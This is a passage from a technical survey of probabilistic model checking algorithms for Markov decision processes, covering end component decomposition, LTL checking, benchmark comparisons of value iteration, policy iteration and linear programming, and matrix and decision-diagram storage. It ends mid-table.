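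The worst case is therefore O(nm), where n is the number of states and random actions. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification*, list later improvements: O(m√m), then O(n²), and then a randomised algorithm whose expected time is almost linear in m. For n = 1 million and m = 3 million, these bounds are about 3 trillion steps for the standard algorithm, 5 billion for O(m√m), 1 trillion for O(n²), and a few million times some logarithmic factors for the randomised algorithm.

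The faster algorithms avoid recomputing all the SCCs after each removal. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019), which contains the randomised algorithm, uses a data structure that keeps the SCCs up to date as transitions are removed. Another technique is to search only near the states that have just lost a transition. In the row of 1,000 states, a search from state 1,000 ends immediately, because no transition leads from it to another state.

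An error in the decomposition can affect every later result. Hartmanns and colleagues got some wrong answers from the sound algorithms in mcsta and suspect that bugs in its code for merging MECs are at least partly responsible. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes how to check a decomposition with a separate, simpler program. The solver supplies evidence that each reported set is an end component and assigns a whole-number rank to each set and each remaining state. Every action that leaves a set must have a possible successor of lower rank. In the five-state example, the goal and the dead end can have rank 0, T rank 1, and the set of I and B rank 2.

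These ranks rule out a larger end component. Such a component would contain several of the ranked sets, and it would need an action leading out of the one with the lowest rank. That action would have a possible successor of even lower rank, which would also have to be in the component, a contradiction.

### Symbolic algorithms and INTERLEAVE

Symbolic engines store sets of states in compressed form, as binary decision diagrams. Theorists therefore measure time by the number of operations on whole sets, such as finding all successors of the states in a set, and space by the number of sets stored at once. The Õ bounds in the table omit logarithmic factors.

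| Symbolic algorithm | Operations | Sets stored |
|---|---|---|
| BASIC (the standard algorithm) | O(n²) | O(log n) |
| LOCKSTEP (2018) | O(n√m) | O(√m) |
| Separator algorithm (2021) | Õ(n^1.5) | Õ(√n) |
| INTERLEAVE (2025) | O(n²) | O(log n) |

LOCKSTEP comes from *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2018). It starts a search from every state that has lost a transition, advances the searches in turn, and stops as soon as one finds a new SCC. The separator algorithm of 2021 looks for a small set of states whose removal breaks a long, thin component into much smaller ones.

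Bansal and Singh (2025) instead removed wasted work from BASIC in their algorithm *INTERLEAVE*. To find SCCs, BASIC picks a state v and computes the set F of all states that v can reach. The SCC of v consists of the states in F that can also reach v. BASIC then treats the rest of F and the states outside F as two separate problems. An action that can lead from a state outside F into F cannot belong to any end component, because no path leads back out of F. BASIC keeps such an action until it has found all the SCCs outside F. INTERLEAVE removes it at once, together with any states that then have no actions left and the actions that can lead to them.

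Bansal and Singh illustrate the saving with six states, P1 to P6, in which P5 leads only to itself. Both algorithms start from P5 and report it as a MEC. BASIC next finds that the other five states form an SCC, but only because of an action in P4 that can also lead to P5. It then has to remove this action, which splits the SCC into two MECs, {P1, P2} and {P3, P4, P6}. INTERLEAVE has already removed the action, so it never computes the SCC of five states.

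Bansal and Singh implemented INTERLEAVE in Storm and compared it with BASIC and LOCKSTEP on 368 models from the QVBS, with a limit of four minutes per run and 4 GB of memory for the decision diagrams. INTERLEAVE solved 168 models, including all 149 that BASIC solved and all 128 that LOCKSTEP solved. On the models that each of them solved, INTERLEAVE was on average 3.81 times as fast as BASIC and 6.41 times as fast as LOCKSTEP. The table shows four of the running times in seconds.

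| Model (parameters) | BASIC | LOCKSTEP | INTERLEAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| `jobs` (10, 3) | 16.1 | 96.6 | 0.44 |
| `csma` (3, 2) | 32.9 | 88.8 | 2.1 |
| `consensus` (6, 2) | 160.8 | over 240 | 28.0 |
| `hecs` (true, 1, 1) | 92.7 | over 240 | 212.0 |

The average of 3.81 is a mean of ratios, so a few models like `jobs`, with a ratio of 36, raise it considerably. INTERLEAVE was slower than BASIC on 24 models, including `hecs`. All three algorithms failed on the remaining 200 models, so a symbolic engine can fail on a model because of the decomposition alone.

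The choice of models limits what these results show. Hartmanns and colleagues selected 366 cases from the QVBS and found that none had a MEC of more than one state, apart from targets and sinks. Bansal and Singh's selection is not identical but comes from the same collection, so they probably measured mostly how quickly each algorithm can establish that a model has nothing to merge. That speed still matters, because tools need to check this before they can rely on interval iteration. How the algorithms compare on models with many large MECs is still open.

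### Why better bounds have lost in practice

LOCKSTEP has a better worst-case bound than BASIC and INTERLEAVE but solved the fewest models. Bansal and Singh also cite an earlier evaluation in which BASIC was faster than newer algorithms with better bounds.

One reason is that BASIC rarely comes close to its worst case. The O(n²) bound allows for up to n rounds, as in the row of 1,000 states, and up to n operations in each round to find the SCCs. But symbolic operations handle whole sets, so the number needed to find an SCC depends on the length of its paths. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues quote a result that implies on the order of 50 operations for an SCC with a million states in which every state can reach every other within 50 steps. If the decomposition also finishes in a few rounds, BASIC needs perhaps a few hundred operations, and an algorithm designed to save rounds can save little.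 LOCKSTEP still has to keep track of the states that lost transitions and run several searches side by side.

The theoretical bounds also count every operation equally, although an operation on a large decision diagram can take far longer than one on a small diagram. A diagram's size depends on how regular the set it represents is, so a set with few states can need a larger diagram than a set with many. INTERLEAVE has the same bound as BASIC, but in the experiments it needed the fewest operations and usually the least memory, because it removes useless actions before it processes them again.

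### Checking LTL formulas

MECs also make it possible to check LTL formulas about what happens over an infinite run. Suppose a robot moves between a base and a cave and can get lost.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| base | wait | base |
| base | go | cave with probability 0.8, lost with probability 0.2 |
| cave | return | base with probability 0.9, lost with probability 0.1 |
| lost | stay | lost |

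The LTL formula `(F cave) & (G F base)` requires the robot to visit the cave at least once and to be at the base infinitely often. No finite part of a run can show that the formula holds, so the tool cannot simply compute the probability of reaching some state of the robot's MDP. It takes four steps instead.

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic automaton, a machine with finite memory that reads the run one state at a time. Here three memory values are enough: 0 if the robot hasn't visited the cave, 1 if it has but isn't at the base now, and 2 if it has and is at the base now. The formula holds if the memory has the value 2 infinitely often.
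2. Build the product, an MDP whose states are pairs of a robot state and a memory value. The actions and probabilities stay the same, and the automaton updates the memory after each move. Of the nine possible pairs, five can occur: (base, 0), (cave, 1), (base, 2), (lost, 0) and (lost, 1).
3. Find the MECs of the product and mark the accepting ones, in which a policy can stay for ever and satisfy the formula. The four MECs are (base, 0) and (base, 2), each with the action wait, and the two lost states. Only (base, 2) is accepting.
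4. Compute the maximum probability of reaching an accepting MEC, which is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The best policy goes to the cave once, returns and then waits for ever. It takes different actions at the base before and after the visit, so it needs the automaton's memory. A policy that looks only at the robot's current state satisfies the formula with probability 0, because the robot either always waits and never sees the cave, or keeps leaving the base and eventually gets lost.

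The method works because of a theorem by de Alfaro from 1999, which *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) restates. Under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Whether the run satisfies the formula depends only on which end component this is. Once a policy has reached an accepting end component, it can keep visiting all of that component's states forever.

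For many formulas the third step is more complicated, because the automaton may also require that some event happens only finitely often. A MEC that contains the event may still have a smaller end component without it, so the tool removes the states where the event occurs and decomposes the rest again. A typical case is a formula with k pairs of requests and grants, which requires that any request that occurs infinitely often is also granted infinitely often. If a MEC contains a request without its grant, the tool removes the states with that request. According to Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, the basic symbolic method takes O(n² · min(n, k)) operations for such formulas, and they reduce this to O(n√(m log n)). In their tests on academic examples, the gain was around 30%.

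The automaton has to be deterministic because the correct transition in a nondeterministic automaton may depend on how the run continues, and in an MDP the continuation depends on chance events that have not happened yet. In the worst case, the number of states in the deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is 65,536 for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5. No algorithm can avoid doubly exponential running time for all formulas, because LTL model checking of MDPs is complete for doubly exponential time.

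Short formulas often need only a few automaton states. With a three-state automaton, the product for the full Orchard game would have at most 67,407 states, three times as many as the game. Checking PCTL formulas avoids the problem, because the running time grows only linearly with formula length.

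## Eighty benchmarks on which value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming were compared

Most questions about an MDP, including whether it satisfies an LTL formula, end with computing a reachability probability. The tools in QComp, the field's main competition, all use some form of value iteration for this step by default. Policy iteration and linear programming give exact answers in theory. Hartmanns and colleagues compared all three methods on 80 benchmark cases to find out whether the field had concentrated on the wrong family of algorithms.

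Both exact methods are easiest to follow on a very small model, so the example below uses the two-armed chain with n = 2 and an added jump action.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | move | 1 or −1, with probability 1/2 each |
| 1 | move | goal or 0, with probability 1/2 each |
| −1 | move | dead end or 0, with probability 1/2 each |
| −1, 0 and 1 | jump | goal or dead end, with probability 1/2 each |

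The tool has to find the maximum probability of reaching the goal from state 0.

### Policy iteration

Value iteration keeps a list of estimates. Policy iteration keeps a complete policy and repeats two steps:

1. **Evaluate.** Compute the probability of reaching the goal from every state under the current policy. A fixed policy leaves a Markov chain, so the solver has one linear equation per undecided state.
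2. **Improve.** In each state, use these values to compare the actions, and switch if another action is strictly better.

The algorithm stops when no state switches. If the first policy jumps everywhere, it takes three rounds on the small model:

| Round | Action in −1, 0, 1 | Value of −1, 0, 1 | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | jump, jump, jump | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | State 1, where moving is worth 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4 |
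| 2 | jump, jump, move | 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 | State 0, where moving is worth 1/2 · 3/4 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 5/8 |
| 3 | jump, move, move | 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 | None |

In the third round, solving x(0) = ½ · x(1) + ¼ and x(1) = ½ + ½ · x(0) gives x(0) = 2/3. Moving in state −1 would be worth only 1/3, so the jump remains the policy's choice there.

Each new policy is better than the one before, so no policy repeats. There are only finitely many policies (eight in this model), so the algorithm ends with an optimal policy and its exact value. With n = 30 and the same starting policy, the algorithm needs 32 rounds in exact arithmetic, each with 59 equations to solve. Interval iteration needed about 21 billion updates on the chain of that length without jumps.

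### The linear program

A linear program asks for the values of some variables that minimise or maximise a sum, subject to linear inequalities. For a maximum reachability probability, it has one variable x(s) per undecided state and one constraint per action:

minimise Σ x(s)

subject to x(s) ≥ Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′) for every undecided state s and every action a in s,

with 0 ≤ x(s) ≤ 1, the value 1 for goal states and the value 0 for states that cannot reach the goal. In the small model, the constraints are:

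- x(0) ≥ ½ · x(1) + ½ · x(−1) and x(0) ≥ ½
- x(1) ≥ ½ + ½ · x(0) and x(1) ≥ ½
- x(−1) ≥ ½ · x(0) and x(−1) ≥ ½

Together, the constraints require that a Bellman update raises no value. Any list of values that satisfies them lies at or above the true values, by the argument that justifies optimistic value iteration. The true values also satisfy the constraints, so they are the list with the smallest sum. In the example, x(−1) ≥ ½, so x(0) ≥ ½ · x(1) + ¼. Substituting the constraint for x(1) gives x(0) ≥ ½ + ¼ · x(0), so x(0) ≥ 2/3 and x(1) ≥ 5/6. All three lower bounds can hold with equality at once, so the minimum sum is ½ + 2/3 + 5/6 = 2.

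For a minimum probability, the linear program maximises the sum and reverses the inequalities. The graph search must then first find the states whose minimum probability is 0 and fix their values. Without this step, the program for the five-state example in the first section would return 0.5 for states I and B, the largest of the extra solutions, instead of the true minimum of 0. For expected rewards, the program adds each state's reward to the right-hand side of that state's constraints.

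Model checkers pass the linear program to a general-purpose solver. Most solvers offer the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible region, and interior-point (or barrier) methods, which move through its interior.

### Worst cases on paper

Without discounting, linear programming is the only one of the three methods that avoids an exponential worst case, and Hartmanns and colleagues know of no other polynomial approach. The polynomial bound holds for barrier methods and is "weakly" polynomial, which means it also depends on the number of digits in the probabilities.

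*On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) gives reasons not to expect much from this bound. The LP algorithms with a proven polynomial running time were impractical for most MDPs, and the simplex method seemed prone to the same kind of worst case as the other two methods. The paper also reports that policy iteration can need exponentially many rounds, whatever the discount factor, if it improves only one state per round. The standard version, which improves every state it can, takes polynomial time for any fixed discount factor. LP solvers have improved a great deal since, which is one reason to repeat the comparison.

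### A jump that leads solvers to 1/2

Policy iteration and linear programming give exact results only if the arithmetic is exact. Hartmanns and colleagues tested the implementations on the jump model with increasing values of n.

The true maximum probability of reaching the goal from state 0 is 2/3 for every n. The best policy moves in every state except −(n−1), the last one before the dead end, where it jumps. On each trip away from state 0, the run reaches the goal by moves alone with probability 2⁻ⁿ. It reaches state −(n−1) with twice that probability, and the jump there reaches the goal half the time. A trip that doesn't return to state 0 therefore has three equally likely outcomes, and the run reaches the goal in two of them. By symmetry, the minimum is 1/3.

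The table gives the largest n for which each method, with its default settings, came within 0.01 of the true values.

| Method | Largest n with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Policy iteration in Storm | 20 |
| LP with COPT, CPLEX or Gurobi | 18 |
| LP with HiGHS or Mosek | 22 |
| LP with GLPK | 24 |
| LP with Glop | 25 |
| LP with lp_solve | 28 |
| LP with SoPlex (floating-point) | 34 |

For larger n, these LP solvers all return about 1/2 for both the minimum and the maximum, except that as n grows, Glop and GLPK initially get only the maximum wrong. With n = 35 the model has 71 states, and no floating-point LP solver gets the maximum right. If the goal represents a failure, a tool that relies on such a solver will report that `P<0.6 [ F fail ]` is true, although a policy exists that fails with probability 2/3.

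The cause is the solver's feasibility tolerance, the amount by which a solution may violate a constraint and still count as valid. Suppose x(0) is set to ½ and every other variable to the smallest value its own constraints permit. Then x(n−1) is 3/4, x(n−2) is 5/8, and so on to x(1) = ½ + 2⁻ⁿ, and every state on the other arm has the value ½. This solution violates only the constraint for moving in state 0, by 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. Gurobi's default tolerance is one millionth, so it has to reject the solution for n = 18, where the violation is about 1.9 millionths, but the wrong solution passes for n = 19, where the violation is 0.95 millionths.

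Hartmanns and colleagues varied the tolerance in Gurobi and HiGHS. Both solvers were right up to n = 12 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and up to 15, 18, 22, 25 and 28 as the tolerance was tightened tenfold at a time to 10⁻⁹. Each limit is the largest n for which 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ exceeds the tolerance, so tightening the tolerance tenfold raises the limit by three or four states but doesn't remove it. Policy iteration probably fails for a similar reason, because in state 1 moving is at first only 2⁻ⁿ better than jumping. Storm's exact engine, which calculates with fractions, gave correct answers but took longer. The sound versions of value iteration were also correct, but far too slow for larger n.

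### Policy iteration with an approximate evaluator

Besides rounding, approximate evaluation of policies can make policy iteration inaccurate. To save time, tools often evaluate each policy with an iterative method that stops within some ε of the true values. Hartmanns and colleagues use an MDP with a single choice to prove that the final answer can then be off by more than ε.

| State | Action | Next state |
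|---|---|---|
| s0 | a | s1 |
| s0 | b | s2 |
| s1 | – | goal with probability 0.1, dead end with probability 0.9 |
| s2 | – | goal and dead end with probability δ/2 each, s0 with probability 1 − δ |

Action a wins with probability 0.1. A policy that always picks b eventually leaves the loop and then wins half the time, so the maximum probability of winning is 0.5.

If the first policy picks a, the true value of s2 under that policy is δ/2 + (1 − δ) · 0.1, which equals 0.1 + 0.4δ. The advantage of b over a is small because the evaluation assumes that a run returning to s0 will take a. With ε equal to one millionth and δ to two millionths, the advantage is 0.8 millionths. An evaluator may report 0.100001 for s1 and the exact value for s2, since neither error exceeds ε. But a then looks better than b, so the algorithm stops and returns about 0.1, which is off by 0.4, or about 400,000 times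 the permitted error. The same happens for any ε if δ is below 2.5ε.

To fix this problem, the solver can run interval iteration on the chain and switch to an action only once its lower bound is above the upper bound for every other action. An exact evaluator avoids it altogether.

### How the study was designed

A hand-made model can show that a method fails, but not how often. To measure that, Hartmanns and colleagues collected MDPs from three sources: the QVBS, grid worlds reputed to be hard, and models with MECs of more than one state, which the QVBS cases lack. They kept the cases that at least one algorithm took more than 5 seconds to solve and at least one solved in under 120 seconds. This left 144 cases, which they cut by hand to a varied set of 80 so that one algorithm could run on all of them in about two hours. The set has 50 cases from the QVBS, 18 grid worlds and 12 cases with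 larger MECs. The task is to compute a probability in 35 cases and an expected reward in the other 45.

Each run had 4 processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes, including the time to build the model. The reported running times leave out model building, which is the same for every algorithm. Hartmanns and colleagues ran Storm and mcsta side by side, with ten LP solvers between them, and changed one setting at a time because there were far too many combinations to test. An answer counts as wrong if it differs from a reference result by more than one part in a thousand. This is lenient, since value iteration's stopping threshold was one millionth. Nine of the 80 cases have no reference result, so an error there would go unnoticed.

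Hartmanns and colleagues published the study in a journal on 9 March 2026. The figures quoted from it come from the preprint, and the journal's final text may differ in detail. The logs, scripts and tool versions are public in tquatmann's GitHub repository, *Benchmark Data for The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, which also gives the exact command for every run.

The selection rule affects the results because the study ranks the algorithms only on cases that at least one of them solved within two minutes. Value iteration is usually the fastest, so many cases may have qualified because value iteration could solve them in that time.

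### Results on the 80 cases

The first comparison was between plain value iteration and the LP solvers, without any optimisation except the graph search.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration, mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| LP, Gurobi, Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| LP, Gurobi, mcsta | 45 | 1 | 34 |
| LP, COPT | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| LP, HiGHS | 38 | 1 | 41 |
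| LP, Mosek | 32 | 0 | 48 |
| LP, CPLEX | 28 | 1 | 51 |
| LP, Glop | 19 | 0 | 61 |
| LP, SoPlex (floating-point) | 11 | 1 | 68 |
| LP, SoPlex (exact) | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| LP, GLPK | 7 | 0 | 73 |
| LP, lp_solve | 6 | 0 | 74 |
| LP, Z3 (exact) | 1 | 0 | 79 |

**Value iteration.** Plain value iteration was the fastest method, but about one in fifteen of Storm's answers was wrong, even by a lenient standard. The three sound variants (optimistic value iteration, interval iteration and sound value iteration) were modestly slower and gave no wrong answers in Storm, where the first two each solved 77 cases. None of the three was clearly best, and switching from Storm to mcsta changed the running time about as much as switching the algorithm. This weakens earlier claims that interval iteration is clearly the slowest. In mcsta, optimistic value iteration gave 2 wrong answers, sound value iteration 13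 and interval iteration 12. Suspected bugs in mcsta's MEC code may explain these errors, since a proof that an algorithm is sound doesn't rule out mistakes in the program.

**Linear programming.** The best LP solver left 32 cases unsolved, against one for value iteration. Among LP methods too, a polynomial-time guarantee brought no advantage, as Gurobi's barrier method, which has one, solved 42 cases, while its dual simplex method, which has none, solved 47. Increasing the number of threads from 4 to 16 raised the number of cases Gurobi solved from 49 to 55.

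The tolerance mattered less here than on the jump model. In a separate run with a ten-minute limit, Gurobi gave 9 wrong answers with a tolerance of 10⁻³ and none with 10⁻⁹, and the total time rose only from 209 to 225 minutes. HiGHS went from 8 wrong answers to none, but it gave 2 at 10⁻⁷ and none at 10⁻⁶, so errors don't fall steadily as the tolerance shrinks.

For policy iteration, the most important setting is the method that evaluates each policy. GMRES, a standard iterative method for linear equations, performed best, but it gives no error guarantee. Evaluators without such a guarantee produced between 3 and 10 wrong answers each. Evaluation with optimistic value iteration, or with Gaussian elimination in floating-point arithmetic, produced none. Gaussian elimination with exact fractions solved more cases than either of these two, although each of its operations takes more computation.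 Hartmanns and colleagues suggest that rounding errors make the floating-point versions switch back and forth between actions unnecessarily.

Some of these differences depend on the order of the states and the computer used. Value iteration took two to eight times as long when the tool stored the states in random order, because the updates then passed information in an unhelpful direction. Policy iteration solved 9 fewer cases with a random order. The overall ranking stayed the same on nine computers of different ages, but it was not unusual for two algorithms to differ by 30% on one machine and hardly at all on another in more than ten cases.

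### Solving one component at a time

Topological solving splits a model into its strongly connected components (SCCs) and orders them so that every transition between components leads to a later one. It then solves the components from last to first, using the values already computed for later components. Any of the three algorithms can solve the individual components.

The Orchard game shows why solving one component at a time can help. Fruit never returns to the trees and the raven never steps back, so a run can stay in the same position only if the die shows a fruit that is already gone. In the full game, a component has at most four states: the position before a throw, and up to three throws that change nothing. The solver therefore handles thousands of tiny problems instead of one with 22,469 states. This doesn't help with the two-armed chain, because all its undecided states form one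 component.

On the 80 cases, the topological approach clearly sped up optimistic value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming. It raised the number of cases solved by policy iteration with exact fractions from 27 to 48 or 50, depending on whether the solver split the MDP, the chain of the current policy, or both. The effect on plain value iteration was mixed, and some cases took more than 30 times as long. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute this to how Storm handles models with very many small components.

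### Warm starts

A warm start uses a short run of value iteration to give another algorithm a good starting point. Policy iteration starts with the policy that takes, in each state, the action that looks best according to value iteration's estimates. If that policy is already optimal, one round confirms it. In linear programming, the estimates become bounds on the variables, and for a maximum probability each estimate is a valid lower bound.

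Warm starts helped policy iteration in almost every case, with both floating-point numbers and fractions, and they generally helped linear programming. With a warm start, value iteration quickly finds a nearly correct answer, which policy iteration can then make exact. In exact arithmetic, policy iteration still reaches the correct answer from a misleading start. On the jump model, for example, a few value iteration updates make jumping look best in almost every state, and policy iteration then corrects the choice round by round.

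Giro (2012), in *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking*, had used a similar idea to get exact answers from an ordinary model checker. The simplex method describes each corner by a basis, a selection of columns from the constraint matrix. Giro showed how to translate a policy into a basis by making the constraints for the policy's chosen actions hold with equality. For the optimal policy of the small model, these constraints are x(−1) = ½, x(0) = ½ · x(1) + ½ · x(−1) and x(1) = ½ + ½ · x(0). If the policy is optimal, an exact simplex solver only has to confirm this basis; otherwise, it continues from there to the true optimum. The method requires that the graph search has removed the states with probability 0 and that the policy gives every remaining state some chance of reaching the goal. In Giro's experiments with the dual simplex method, the exact step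 took less time than the value iteration that had supplied the policy.

### Exact fractions and rational search

If all the probabilities in a model are fractions, the answer is a fraction too, and a program can calculate it without rounding. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) explains that value iteration is a poor choice for this because the fractions grow very long. In the example of optimistic value iteration, the state with the equation x = 0.1 + 0.8x has the true value 1/2. Starting from 0, the first three updates give 1/10, 9/50 and 61/250, and after 1,000 updates the denominator has about 700 digits. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports that exact arithmetic is much slower than floating-point arithmetic, and that the gap widens with the number of iterations. Gauss-Seidel updating, usually the faster variant,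 became comparatively slow with fractions, because each sweep computes new fractions from ones it has just lengthened.

Two approaches avoid most of this growth. Hartmanns and Kaminski describe the one Storm uses when a user asks for an exact answer. Storm splits the model into components and runs policy iteration, solving the equations by Gaussian elimination. This usually takes few rounds, so the fractions grow less.

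The other approach is rational search. It runs value iteration in floating-point arithmetic, looks for a simple fraction close to each result, and checks the fractions exactly. If the check fails, it continues the floating-point updates and tries again later. In the small Orchard game with the four-sided die, when one cherry is left and the raven is one step away, value iteration might stop at 0.666666. The search would propose 2/3, and the exact update ½ + ¼ · 2/3 = 2/3 confirms it. This check proves the result only if the equations have a single solution, so rational search always merges MECs first.

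Rational search was always correct but solved only 25 of the 80 cases. Policy iteration with exact fractions and topological solving solved 50, and it solved more with a warm start. The sound floating-point methods solved 77, so exact methods still solve substantially fewer models.

Exactness matters most when a claim depends on a threshold. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) tests the claim that a probability is at most 1/2 on an MDP without loops, where the true value is slightly higher but rounds to exactly 0.5 in double precision. In the test of PRISM, Storm and mcsta, only Storm's exact mode rejected the claim.

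### Two hundred models that defeat value iteration

Hartmanns and colleagues separately tested one more collection, the premise set, named after a research prototype for monitoring systems while they run. The monitor receives a series of imperfect sensor readings and has to calculate the risk of letting the system continue, given those readings. The prototype turns this conditional probability into a reachability problem by building an MDP along the recorded readings, 50 to 1,000 steps long, and sending runs that don't fit the readings back to the start. Only a small share of runs fit a long series, so most return to the start again and again, as on the two-armed chain.

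On these 200 models, the ranking reverses, and policy iteration and linear programming are clearly better than value iteration, which is wrong on many of them. In an earlier round of experiments with the same models, Gurobi always answered in less than a second, but only 155 of its results were correct. The other 45 were completely wrong, and most of those were 0. Optimistic value iteration gave no wrong answers but finished on only 116 models. Policy iteration with fractions was the best exact method. A warm start did not help, because the value iteration that supplied it was slow.

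An output of 0 is especially harmful in this application because an operator would take it to mean that continuing carries no risk. These models are also the closest in the study to a practical safety decision.

### Which method to use, and what the comparison leaves out

Hartmanns and colleagues consider optimistic value iteration a sensible default. It is nearly as fast as plain value iteration, and its answers have a proven error bound, apart from rounding errors. Policy iteration with a warm start also does well, but the fast version lacks this guarantee. For a model in which runs keep returning to the start and rarely finish, the evidence favours policy iteration with exact fractions, as long as the model is small enough. Linear programming has the best worst-case bound on running time but was almost always slower than the others. It is still useful for particular models, some of which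 Gurobi or COPT solves much faster than value iteration does, and for problems with several objectives, which fit naturally into a linear program.

No single algorithm came close to the performance of an ideal choice made separately for each case. If one particular model takes too long, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend trying four configurations:

- value iteration in Storm, solving one component at a time and merging MECs
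- policy iteration in Storm with GMRES, solving the chain of each policy one component at a time
- value iteration in mcsta on a model that it has first reduced to its essential states
- interval iteration in mcsta

The fastest of the four methods was close to the ideal choice on most of the 80 cases. Two of the four use plain value iteration and one uses an evaluator without guarantees, so anyone making a safety claim would still need to confirm the result with a sound or exact method. Predicting the best algorithm from a model's structure remains an open problem.

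The comparison covers only models that fit into memory as a complete list of transitions. For the QVBS cases, both tools had to build this list within five minutes. Hartmanns and colleagues left out symbolic engines, methods that build only part of a model, and model-building time, which can exceed solving time. In the earlier round, solving took longer than building in both tools for only 18 of 367 QVBS cases, even counting only those that took at least a second in total. So for most standard benchmarks, a faster numerical algorithm would do little to increase the size of model that a tool can check.

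## Twelve professors and a poll: sparse matrices, decision diagrams and tensors

Because tools often spend longer building a model than solving it, the size of the models they can check depends largely on how they store them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*, illustrate the problem with N professors who have to answer a Doodle poll for a faculty meeting. Each professor is Away from the inbox, Doodling (filling in the poll) or Done. In each step, a professor who is Away notices the email with probability p and starts Doodling. A professor who is Doodling finishes with probability q, or gets interrupted and is Away again. All professors move at the same time, and each has their own p and q. The goal is to compute the probability that all of them are Done within H steps.

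The model has 3ᴺ joint states, which is 531,441 for twelve professors and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Two professors are enough to show how the different representations work:

| Probability per step | Professor 1 | Professor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From Away to Doodling | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| From Doodling to Done | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Professor 1 is Done within three steps with probability 0.3 · 0.8 + 0.7 · 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.408, and professor 2 with probability 0.32. The professors don't influence each other and nobody leaves Done, so the probability that both are Done within three steps is the product, 0.13056. Multiplying also works for twelve or twenty professors, but general-purpose tools don't detect when this is possible. It fails if the professors react to a common event, such as a reminder sent at a random time. The poll therefore tests how well a tool handles many joint states, and the product gives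 the correct answer for comparison.

### The sparse matrix

An explicit engine lists every state and, for each one, the transitions with a probability above 0. Three of the nine rows for two professors are:

| Current state | Next states |
|---|---|
| (Away, Away) | (Away, Away) 0.42, (Away, Doodling) 0.28, (Doodling, Away) 0.18, (Doodling, Doodling) 0.12 |
| (Away, Done) | (Away, Done) 0.7, (Doodling, Done) 0.3 |
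| (Done, Done) | (Done, Done) 1 |

The full matrix has 81 entries, of which 25 are nonzero. Each professor has five possible moves, so N professors have 5ᴺ nonzero entries. For twelve professors, that is 244 million, or about 459 per state, compared with two per state in the Orchard game. At 12 bytes per entry (a probability and a column number), the matrix takes 2.9 GB, while a list of one value per state takes 4 MB. With fourteen professors, the matrix takes 73 GB. With twenty, it would take about 1,100 terabytes, and the list of values 28 GB.

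Disk storage can raise the limit somewhat, but each added professor multiplies the number of entries by five. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) lists disk-based checking as a core function of mcsta.

### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram saves memory by storing identical parts of a table only once. A binary decision diagram represents a yes/no function, such as whether a state belongs to a set. Each inner node tests one bit of the input, and every path ends at one of two leaves, true or false. The tool merges identical subgraphs and drops any test whose two branches lead to the same node. For the Orchard game, Volk and colleagues represented the set of all 22,469 states with a diagram of 88 nodes. A multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD) has one leaf for each different number, so it can also store a transition matrix.

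For two professors, the 9 × 9 matrix consists of nine 3 × 3 blocks, one for each pair of a current and a next state of professor 1. Four blocks are zero. Each of the other five is professor 2's own 3 × 3 matrix multiplied by one of professor 1's probabilities. If p and q were 1/2 for both professors, four of these five blocks would be identical, and the diagram would need to store only two different nonzero blocks. With the probabilities in the example, the factors are 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, so all five blocks differ and the diagram cannot share any of them.

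This difference grows quickly with the number of professors. If p and q are 1/2 for all twelve, the 244 million nonzero entries have only 13 different values, and a diagram whose nodes branch three ways, one branch per state of a professor, needs 312 inner nodes. Real tools use two bits per professor, which changes the count a little. If every professor has different probabilities, almost every nonzero entry is a different product. The diagram then needs about 244 million inner nodes, as many as the matrix has nonzero entries, plus a leaf for each different value.

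Holtzen, Junges and colleagues measured this effect in *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (2021), using a similar model of factories whose workers go on strike and return to work. Each factory has two states and its own probabilities. For ten factories, the matrix has about 1.05 million entries and its diagram has 1.9 million nodes.

The diagram's size also depends on the order of the tests. The count of 312 is for a diagram that tests one professor's current and next state before moving on to another. A diagram that tested all the current states before any of the next states would have to encode the whole joint state halfway down, which takes at least 531,441 nodes for twelve professors, even if p and q are 1/2 for everyone.

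A small diagram for the matrix doesn't guarantee a small one for the values. After two Bellman updates on the two-professor model, the values of the nine states are 0.048, 0.12, 0.24, 0.16, 0.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. All nine differ, so the diagram needs a leaf for each state and saves nothing. Hahn and Hartmanns (2020), in *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking*, found the same on a seven-state model of a protocol for choosing network addresses, where every state has a different value after five updates. In general, value iteration produces many intermediate values, even if the final ones would compress well.

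### What each engine compresses

Tools combine these data structures in different ways, and PRISM's *Computation engines* and *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* describe the main options:

| Engine | Transitions | Values during the calculation |
|---|---|---|
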